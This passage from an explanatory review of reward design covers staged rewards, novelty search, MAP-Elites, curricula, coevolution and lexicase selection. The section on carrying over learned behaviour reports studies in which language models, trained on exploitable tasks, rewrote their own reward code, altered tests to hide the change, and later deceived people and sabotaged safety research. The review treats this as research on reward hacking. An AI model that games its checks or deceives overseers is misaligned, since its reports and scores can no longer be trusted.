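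A comparison on three of these benchmarks suggests that the benefit came from having the grader write explanations. Training on verdicts from a grader that didn't examine the steps gave 33.5%, compared with 34.0% for a grader that judged the steps without explanations and 41.1% for one that wrote them. Random rewards brought no improvement.

Another method did better on the three benchmarks, with 44.0%. It used the judgements to decide which steps received credit or blame for the verdict. If a solution scored above its group's average, only the steps judged correct received the advantage, and if it scored below average, only the steps judged incorrect did. A correct step was therefore rewarded only when the whole solution scored above average. The model could still exploit this method without a penalty on steps, by making its solutions so long that the grader missed most of the errors.

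A designer can also make the process reward conditional on success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the program. This reverses the rule from Capture the Flag, where the stage reward stopped once a controller won. A program that fails can't earn points for reasonable-looking steps, but the process reward also can't help a model that never succeeds.

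### From one stage to the next

Staged scoring relies on carrying over what a search has learned in one stage to the next, which can include behavior that doesn't suit the later stage. Some of Popov's agents learned a grasp that earned the rewards for reaching and grasping but was unsuitable for stacking.

DeepSeek limited this risk by introducing its less reliable reward late. In the final phase of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used scores from a model of human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit them. Staged scoring usually puts the less reliable signal first, which leaves much more time for an exploit to develop and affect later learning.

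*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether exploits carry over between tasks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded falsifying a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a task it had not trained on, in which it could alter the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model that had not trained on the series never altered its reward code in 100,000 trials. The trained model's rate would predict about 137 cases in that many trials, so chance can't explain the difference.

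The rate of tampering is low, and the researchers had built the early tasks to reward exploits. Training the model to stop exploiting those tasks reduced tampering in the last task but did not eliminate it. This result is more troubling for anyone scoring in stages, because correcting an early stage afterwards may not undo everything the model learned there.

In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to exploit tests, then trained it on coding tasks whose tests it could exploit in those ways. Once the model had learned to use the exploits, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research in other settings. When the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.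 Whether misbehaviour spreads to other settings seems to depend on how training presents an exploit as well as on whether the exploit earns a reward.

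## Rewarding novelty and variety instead

A designer who can't find a stage reward that leads toward the target can stop rewarding progress. Lehman and Stanley proposed this as an answer to deception. In their method, novelty search, a candidate scores well by behaving differently from earlier candidates, and the program checks for the target only to know when to stop.

### How novelty search works

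The designer first chooses a *description of behaviour*, a list of numbers that the program records during each trial. For a robot in a maze, the description can be the place where the robot stops. The designer also decides how to measure the distance between two descriptions.

The program compares each new candidate with the current population and with an *archive* of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in this combined group:

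$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours. If the novelty is above a set threshold, the candidate also joins the archive. The most novel candidates become parents, and everything else works as in an ordinary evolutionary search.

In the lamp robot example, the lamp is 100 cm to the east, with a wall 5 cm in front of it. Suppose four earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (95, 0), (95, 10) and (95, −10), in centimetres from the start. The first never moved and the other three ran into the wall. With $k = 3$, two new robots score as follows.

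| New robot | Stops at | Centimetres gained | Distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into the wall | (95, 4) | 94 | 4, 6, 14 | 8 |
| Drives partway round the wall | (28, 96) | −20 | 100, 109, 117 | 109 |

Scoring by closeness favours the first robot, while scoring by novelty favours the second. The second robot's advantage is temporary, because once three others have stopped within a few centimetres of (28, 96), another that stops there scores very little. Robots that get further round the wall then score higher. The archive records places the population has left, so they don't count as new again later.

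Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why searching for novelty is usually faster than trying every possible controller. First, many different controllers do the same thing, so a thousand ways of wiring a robot to hit the same corner count as one behaviour. Second, they used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has found all the easy ways for a walking robot to fall over, a robot can only do something new by staying upright for longer.

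### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot with six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. They designed two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the harder maze, the robot has to pass through places where it would score much lower for closeness to the goal. They compared novelty search with a search that scored robots on how close to the goal they finished, and with one that chose parents at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

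| | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze, average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
| Harder maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 of 40 for closeness in the harder maze, which makes no real difference.) The successful novelty runs in that maze tested 35,109 robots on average. Selecting for closeness worked no better than selecting at random. Because the researchers designed the mazes to be deceptive, the results show how much novelty can help when a score misleads the search, but not how often scores mislead it.

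The walking experiment was less tailored to the method. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and it could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. One search rewarded distance travelled, while the other rewarded novelty, measured from each robot's position at one-second intervals.

Over 50 runs, novelty search produced controllers that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. The best controller from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search walked 6.8. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, probably because a long fall scores better than a first clumsy attempt at stepping. But the novelty results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04, so a single novelty run could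 easily do worse than a single run that rewarded distance.

### What the designer still chooses

The description of behaviour brings back some of the designer's knowledge about the target. Lehman and Stanley described the maze robots by where they stopped because the task was to reach a place. They also tried other descriptions in the harder maze:

- Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial gives a description of 400 numbers, but novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before.
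- Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower. It still solved the maze.
- Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, the same number that the closeness score uses, reduced the successes to 11 of 40.

The last description fails because it treats distant places as the same. If a robot has already stopped in a dead end 30 cm from the goal, another robot that is 30 cm from the goal on the correct route does not count as new. The squares lose information too, but they merge only places that are close together.

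The last row of the table shows the result when useless variety is easy to find. With two outer walls gone, a robot can always stop somewhere new by driving out of the maze in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, write that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large. The maze results suggest that the length of the behaviour description is a poor guide to whether the space is too large. Novelty search failed in the open maze with a description of two numbers but worked in the closed maze with one of 400. The number of irrelevant behaviours that candidates can easily reach seems to be what matters.

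### A grid with one winner per cell

Mouret and Clune took a different approach in MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). It keeps the score but limits which candidates compete on it. The designer chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid. The search then runs as follows:

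1. The program generates some random candidates, measures their scores and features, and puts each one in the matching cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its features. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the copy moves in. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
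4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the computing time runs out.

A poor early candidate can survive here because it competes only with candidates like itself. Suppose the grid divides the floor into squares by where the lamp robot stops, and the score is centimetres gained. The robot partway round the wall scores −20, so in an ordinary search it would lose to every robot that had run into the wall. In the grid, it keeps its square until a higher-scoring robot stops there. If 50 squares are filled, it is also the parent of about 20 of every 1,000 new robots, however low its score. Robots that run into the wall can't take over the population as they would in an ordinary search, because they all belong in the same few squares.

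A designer can also make an intermediate signal one axis of the grid instead of rewarding it. Mouret and Clune did this with simulated soft robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff, bone-like material. Earlier searches had hardly used the stiff material, but rewarding its use might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew how much to encourage. So they made the amount of stiff material an axis, and the search looked for the fastest robot at every level.

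The same approach could work for the lamp robot. If the time spent facing the lamp is a feature and reaching the lamp is the score, robots that turn toward it and stay put can't displace one that drives there backwards. But until a robot reaches the lamp, all the robots in a cell tie, so the grid helps only by keeping many kinds of robot available for mutation.

In one test, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on a simulated retina of eight pixels. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary search did. More surprisingly, its best network also performed better, even though performance was the ordinary search's only aim. The final networks often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, so networks that were good in one region had served as steps toward good networks in another.

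MAP-Elites produced a far greater variety of soft robots than the other searches, but its best robot was not significantly faster than their best. Mouret and Clune describe their paper as a preliminary draft, and only five to eight of the ten planned runs per method had finished. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the method also needs a large number of evaluations. The grid grows quickly as the designer adds features. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

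### Variety compared with subgoals

In an earlier paper, *Overcoming the Bootstrap Problem in Evolutionary Robotics Using Behavioral Diversity* (2009), Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux evolved neural networks to control a light-seeking robot. They compared rewarding several subgoals on the way to the full task with rewarding a robot both for its score on the task and for behaving differently from the rest of the population.

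Both versions treated the rewards as separate objectives instead of adding them up. One candidate then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A robot that scores zero on the task can therefore survive if no other robot behaves as unusually, so selection can favor some robots over others before any robot succeeds.

Rewarding variety gave similar results to rewarding subgoals but needed less direction from the designers, who only had to decide how to compare two behaviours and didn't need to know which steps lead to the target. Variety is therefore attractive when nobody knows the steps, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it when they are known. The experiment also covers only one kind of task.

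### Exploits in a varied population

Novelty search gives no points for progress, so there is no stage reward to exploit. A candidate can still score as novel in ways the designer never intended, as the robots outside the maze did. Novelty search may even reward exploiting simulator faults more than staged scoring does. A search that rewarded landing in new places would presumably have kept the Sims creatures that a simulator error threw into the air. Layzell's radio receivers might also have done well if he had rewarded new output signals, because the signals they picked up changed with the activity of nearby computers.

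The soft robots show that a grid can confine an exploit and make it visible. Mouret and Clune's maps had a narrow strip of unusually fast robots where about 7% of the available space was filled. All of them were upright sheets one cube thick, and some quirk of the simulator let them outperform thicker robots. An ordinary search might have returned one of these sheets as its winner, with no other designs for comparison. In the grid, the sheets occupied a single column, and the fastest robots of other sizes were kept alongside them.

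This protection depends on the exploit being limited to a few cells, but in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), it worked in many. The researchers used MAP-Elites to evolve images for AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, such as starfish or baseball. Each class had its own cell, and an image's score was AlexNet's confidence that it belonged to that class. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but people could not recognise what most of the images were supposed to show. Many contained a feature or two of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball, often repeated across the image.

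Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same result, so the grid neither caused nor prevented the problem. The fault was in the final measure, which was the same in every cell. Maintaining variety can stop one exploit from taking over a population, but it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing everywhere.

### Novelty together with a target

Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and a target score to refine it. They don't claim that novelty search is better in general than rewarding the target. They also describe Mouret's repetition of the maze experiment, in which rewarding only novelty solved the maze soonest, while combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

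They also suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet a minimal criterion, much as living things can differ in almost any way as long as they reproduce. In the open maze, the criterion could be that the robot stays inside. The criterion works like the filters in Team Darwin United and has the same limitation, since the bootstrap problem returns if no early candidate can pass.

### Archives in program search

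Grids like these are now common in systems where a language model writes the candidates. AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites as an inspiration for its program database but give no further details, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out. OpenEvolve divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and keeps a grid for each.

*RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval algorithms, uses the same arrangement to avoid getting stuck on the best program so far. Its two features are code length and how much a program's text differs from that of other programs. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a language-model agent gets a summary of the best programs in each grid after each attempt, along with good programs from neighbouring islands, and decides which ones to build on. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) compares a new method of designing robot bodies with MAP-Elites.

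Code length and differences in text are easy to measure, but they describe a program's text rather than its behaviour. Two programs that behave identically can occupy different cells because one has longer comments. An exploit can also be almost the same length as the program it came from. Deleting five characters, as in the compression example, would usually leave the program in the same cell of a length-based grid, where its higher score would let it replace the original. Behavioural features, such as how many tokens a compression policy keeps, would separate the exploit from the original.

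Evidence on whether archives improve program search is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with keeping only the highest-scoring programs, and surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. The better form replaced the regular grid with a fixed number of irregular cells, so the number of cells doesn't grow as features are added. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used a language model to help reject new programs that were nearly identical to existing ones, which improved results on the circle-packing problem.

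Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such systems need this machinery. They ran ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each. One simple method repeatedly generated programs with a language model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other prompted the model with randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

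ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so the exact counts could easily change. But the comparison suggests that variety is less scarce when a language model writes the candidates. A random mutation of a maze robot usually produces another robot much like it, whereas a language model can propose a completely different algorithm at any time. *The Little Scientist* (2026) also found little difference between systems. On a test measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both reached 0.862 and ShinkaEvolve about 0.855. This result covers only one task, and all three systems maintain variety in some way, so it can't show how a system that doesn't would perform.

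Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the problem they gave to the search. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, every method had improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could more easily search a wider class of functions. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

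## Changing the task, the start or the comparison instead of the score

Gideoni and colleagues made good programs easier to reach by rewriting their problem, without changing the score. Designers can get a similar effect by making the task easier at first or by starting from better candidates. They can also keep all their measurements and change only how selection compares candidates.

### Slower prey and a lighter robot

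Gomez and Miikkulainen's 1997 prey-capture experiment was an early success for staged tasks. A neural network controlled a predator that had to catch moving prey. The first prey was easy to catch, and later prey moved faster and had a longer head start. Predators evolved on the difficult prey from the beginning tended to settle on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, which helped a little but didn't work in new surroundings. Predators that had gone through the stages hunted more effectively and in more varied situations.

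Stages can greatly reduce the number of controllers a search has to test. Suppose one random controller in 100 catches motionless prey, but only one in 100 million catches the fastest prey. If one in 100 mutated copies of each stage's winners can handle the next stage, four stages take about 400 controllers instead of about 100 million. The saving depends on success at one stage making success at the next much more likely.

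With stage rewards, a candidate can earn an intermediate reward without reaching the target. Staged tasks avoid this problem because the candidate has to complete each task to score. A predator, for example, scores only by catching prey. But the designer has to build a series of tasks, and a candidate may complete an easy one in a way that doesn't help with later ones.

Two years after the experiment with the bicycle that rode in circles, Randløv (2000) proposed making a task easier by changing how the simulated world responds to actions, while leaving the reward the same. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, the learner begins with helpful physics, which gradually change back to the original. *Shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits Randløv with first formalising this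 idea, known as "training wheels".

In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) tried training wheels on a real robot, a single leg that hopped while attached to a boom. A motor swung the leg back and forth, and the learner set the middle angle and size of the swing. The reward was the robot's average speed, or zero if it did something that might damage it, such as landing on its ankle. To make hopping easier, the researchers removed some or all of the 185 grams that stood in for batteries and electronics.

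They sampled the whole range of settings at each weight, so they could measure how much of it earned any reward. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Robot's weight | Settings that earned a reward | Chance that five random settings all earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 600 g (full weight) | 20% | 33% |
| 505 g | 25% | 24% |
| 415 g | 46% | 5% |

The learner tried settings up to two degrees apart and moved toward the better ones. If it started where every nearby setting earned zero, it wandered at random. Removing the weight more than doubled the region in which it could learn. Heim and colleagues show typical learning runs but no success rates, so these percentages measure how often a search can start, not how often it succeeds.

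Restoring the robot's full weight in one step was risky, because the best setting for the lightest robot was only just inside the region that earned a reward at full weight. A learner that had not quite reached that setting could end up outside that region, with no reward to guide it. Training at 505 grams in between solved this, because the rewarded region at that weight extended well around the lightest robot's best setting.

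A gradual change like Randløv's would avoid such jumps, but it is hard to build into a machine. The researchers also used a map of every setting to help judge when to switch, which they expect will be impossible to make for most robots.

The Max Planck group found in a simple simulation that starting some trials in states where failure was already certain could make learning faster and more reliable.

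### Habits that suit only the easy task

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of staged tasks, describes the approach as depending on an agent's ability to transfer knowledge between tasks. An agent can transfer bad habits just as easily as useful knowledge.

In the first stage of *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), a simulated bicycle starts every trial at 4 metres per second. Later stages widen the range of speeds and add sharper turns. A bicycle needs different steering at different speeds and is harder to keep upright when moving slowly. But a controller can do well in the first stage while ignoring its speed almost completely, and it then has to unlearn this.

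Unlearning the first stage can take more experience than that stage saved. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) tested an extreme case with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. The second task was the same as the first, but with the controls reversed. A learner that started with the old policy needed far more experience than one that started from scratch. The paper's own method, which adjusts the old policy's actions to suit the new system, was unaffected. Designers are unlikely to reverse the controls between stages, but Christensen and Dorigo's connected robots may have had a milder version of the same problem when holes appeared in the floor.

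The designer can adjust the difficulty to the learner's progress. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the terrain for one task becomes harder after a trial that ends at or near the goal and easier after any other. This keeps a robot from moving on long before it is ready, but a robot can still advance with a method that won't work on harder ground. The project also phased in some rewards and some of the rules for ending a trial, so its results don't isolate the effect of the terrain.

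Changing the task can also remove an unintended solution. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) tuned its rewards once and then kept them fixed, even for new tasks. The researchers wanted the robot to jump a gap, but the easiest policy to discover was to roll through it. They put a beam in the gap instead of adding a reward for jumping, which a robot might collect by hopping on flat ground. They still had to anticipate or notice the rolling first, as they would before correcting a score.

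### Starting near the target

A search can also begin with candidates that already do part of the task, like the running and kicking subroutines that Andre and Teller wrote for Team Darwin United. This weakens the premise that an unintended solution is easier to reach than the target, because the target is now closer, even though the unintended solution may be as easy to find as before.

The bit-string search shows roughly how good the starting point must be. Suppose only the full string of 30 ones earns a point, and the search keeps its starting string until something scores higher. If the starting string has two wrong bits, the search needs about 2,300 trials on average. With six wrong bits, it needs about 1.6 billion, roughly as many as a search that drifts from a random string until it hits the target. A starting string that is 80% correct is therefore almost useless here unless the score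 also rewards some of the remaining steps.

Building working parts takes the designer time and knowledge, and the parts tend to keep the search near the designer's own solution. A language model has learned from many programs, so it can supply varied, plausible candidates without anyone writing them. If enough of those candidates are good, evolution may have little left to improve.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested this by comparing three evolutionary systems with *independent sampling*, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone and the best one is kept. Earlier comparisons had usually given both sides the same number of programs. But an evolutionary system includes the current program and some earlier ones in each prompt, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent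 sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets roughly six times as many attempts.

The researchers used five tasks, three of them about computer systems: serving requests to a language model (PRISM), sending data between cloud providers (Cloudcast), and scheduling transactions. The other two were packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, in which a program places points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With GPT-5 mini, they ran each evolutionary system 40 times on each task and drew 8,000 independent samples per task. They later repeated parts of the comparison with two other models.

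| Model | Task | Evolution's score compared with sampling, at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn | 23% to 28% higher |
| GPT-5 mini | The other four | Between 1% lower and 5% higher |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn | 17% to 26% higher |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1% to 7% higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloudcast | 53% to 59% higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transaction scheduling | 15% to 25% higher |
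| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PRISM | 6% to 15% higher |

Oved and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that evolution's advantage is often "an accounting artifact". For GPT-5 mini, counting tokens instead of programs reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing exploits made a much bigger difference in transaction scheduling, where the best schedule had scored five times as high as sampling because it placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the lead was about 2%.

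A lead of a few percent isn't always small, either. In the 26-circle problem that Ishibashi and colleagues used, the best scores beat the best human result by less than 0.1%. The comparison also stopped when the samples ran out, after about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving then, while the last doubling of the number of samples had added 0 to 4%. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that stopping there favours sampling.

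Independent sampling from a language model uses the score only to pick a winner at the end, so where it did as well as evolution, guidance from the score added little. But in all five tasks some valid programs were better than others, and even random draws produced plenty of valid ones. On the Heilbronn problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, 1,612 of 8,000 attempts were valid. The study did not test a target that candidates either reach or miss completely, so it leaves open whether a search for one would need intermediate scores.

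For such a target, the need for an intermediate signal depends on the model's chance of success. If one sample in 1,000 reaches the target and each sample uses 5,000 tokens, the search needs about 5 million tokens and no intermediate signal. If the chance is one in a billion, it needs about 5 trillion, and a signal that lets the search build on partial successes may be worth the risk.

Independent sampling also prevents selection from spreading unintended solutions, because no program has offspring. In the worst evolutionary run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced. With sampling, an exploit stays a single program among thousands, but it is still chosen if nobody checks, because the highest-scoring program becomes the final choice.

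### Opponents as the measure

In *competitive coevolution*, candidates are scored by how well they compete against other candidates that are also evolving. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) describes it as a way to evolve behaviour that is hard to score on an absolute scale. Karl Sims used it in 1994 to evolve creatures that tried to capture a ball before their opponent did.

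When candidates compete against each other, the task gets harder as they improve, so nobody has to design the stages. Beginners play other beginners, which gives them a reasonable chance of winning. Every candidate competes at the target task itself, so there is no intermediate score to exploit. This solves the bootstrap problem only if beginners sometimes beat each other. In Capture the Flag, random networks never reached the flag, so Nelson still had to reward movement first.

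The drawback is that a win doesn't measure absolute skill. A poor player can beat another poor player, and a population can keep winning new matches without getting any better. Stanley and Miikkulainen describe how strategies can switch back and forth between simple variations, each of which beats the one before.

Their example is a robot that has to avoid a collision. It starts by dodging left, which fails when opponents begin moving left. It then learns to dodge right but forgets how to dodge left, so it fails again when opponents move right. A robot that could do both would escape the cycle, but selection may not favor it. If all current opponents move left, a robot that always dodges right scores the same as one that chooses the correct side.

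| Robot | Wins against current opponents, which all move left | Wins when half the opponents are old ones that move right |
|---|---|---|
| Always dodges left | 0% | 50% |
| Always dodges right | 100% | 50% |
| Chooses the correct side | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the benefit of a *hall of fame*, a collection of strong past players that new candidates must also face. Old opponents make a forgotten skill valuable again, but they also add games. If each of 100 candidates plays 10 current opponents and 10 old ones, a generation takes up to 2,000 games instead of 1,000.

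A robot also needs a neural network that can hold both skills. Stanley and Miikkulainen let networks grow during a run, so that evolution could add a new ability without rewriting the old one. They tested this in a duel between robots and found that growing networks evolved significantly more sophisticated and successful strategies than networks with a fixed structure. This is good evidence for letting networks grow, but it doesn't show that competition beats a well-chosen fitness function, because both kinds of network evolved by competing.

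### Keeping objectives apart

Competition replaces the score with wins and losses. A designer can also keep several measurements separate instead of adding them together, as Mouret and Doncieux did with their subgoals. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Selection then favours candidates that no other candidate dominates.

In the example of the three lamp robots from the comparison of scoring rules, the two objectives are the fraction of the trial spent facing the lamp and the points for arriving early.

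| Robot | Facing the lamp | Points for arrival | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and stays | 1 | 0 | Yes, by the robot that drives forwards |
| Drives backwards | 0 | 80 | No |
| Drives forwards | 1 | 75 | No |

The robot that drives forwards faces the lamp as much as the stationary robot does and also arrives, so it dominates the stationary one. Neither of the two robots that arrive dominates the other, because one is faster and the other faces the lamp. This comparison uses no weights, so a bad choice of weights can't put the stationary robot first.

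This can fix scoring that fails to rank better candidates above the unintended solution, but whether it does depends on which candidates exist. If the robot that drives forwards has not evolved yet, nothing dominates the stationary robot, which survives alongside the one that drives backwards. Before any robot arrives, all the arrival scores are zero, so dominance depends only on facing the lamp, and the stationary robot dominates every robot that faces the lamp less. The population can then fill with stationary robots, just as it could under a weighted sum.

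Adding a third objective that rewards unusual behaviour, as Mouret and Doncieux did, can prevent that. A robot partway round a wall could then survive because few others had been there. Both versions in their experiment used separate objectives, so comparing them shows how much variety helps, but not how much keeping the objectives separate helps.

Each extra objective also weakens selection. If objectives are unrelated and there are no ties, a candidate has a 1 in 4 chance of dominating another on two objectives, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance on ten. In a population of 100 with ten unrelated objectives, fewer than one candidate in ten would be dominated on average, so there would be little basis for rejecting the rest. Real objectives are usually related, which reduces the problem.

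### Test cases in random order

*Lexicase selection*, which Lee Spector introduced for evolving programs, copes better with many measurements. It works like the ordered score, except that the order changes at random every time the program chooses a parent:

1. Put the test cases in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first case.
3. From those, keep only the ones that do best on the next case, and continue until one candidate is left or the cases run out.
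4. If several candidates remain, choose one of them at random.

Suppose three programs have the following results.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| Q | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| R | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

If the random order is 2, 4, 3, 1, test 2 eliminates R. Both P and Q fail test 4, so both stay. Test 3 then eliminates Q, and P becomes the parent. If test 4 comes first, R is the only program that passes and becomes the parent at once.

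Test 4 comes first in a quarter of all orders, so lexicase selection chooses R 25% of the time and P the other 75%. It never chooses Q, because P dominates Q. A search that kept the two programs with the highest totals would keep P and Q and lose the only code that handles test 4. With lexicase selection, P and R can both have offspring, and crossover may combine their abilities.

In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Spector compared lexicase selection with choosing parents by total error, using a set of introductory programming problems. Lexicase selection found working programs more often on most of the problems that either method solved. These problems suit it because a program's result on each test is available separately and different tests often need different code.

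Lexicase selection limits how much candidates that are good at only one step can spread. If a program passes one of 20 tests by a trick, and other programs pass each of the tests it fails, it can become a parent only when the test it passes comes first, which happens 5% of the time. The designer can't accidentally make the trick more valuable by giving that test too many points. MAP-Elites similarly protects unusual candidates, but the designer has to choose the features for its grid, while lexicase selection uses existing test results.

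Lexicase selection does not limit a trick that passes every test. It would have kept GenProg's empty list too, because an empty list passes any number of tests that check only whether the output is in order. It also leaves the bootstrap problem unsolved, since all programs tie if none passes any test.

Lexicase selection also needs each candidate's results on many tests, but an evaluation cascade stops early to save time, so some of those results are missing. Ties are also rare if the cases measure time to the nearest microsecond. The first case then usually decides alone, and a program that is barely faster on it eliminates programs that are much better on all the others. Treating nearly equal results as ties avoids this, but the designer then has to decide how close results must be to count as tied.
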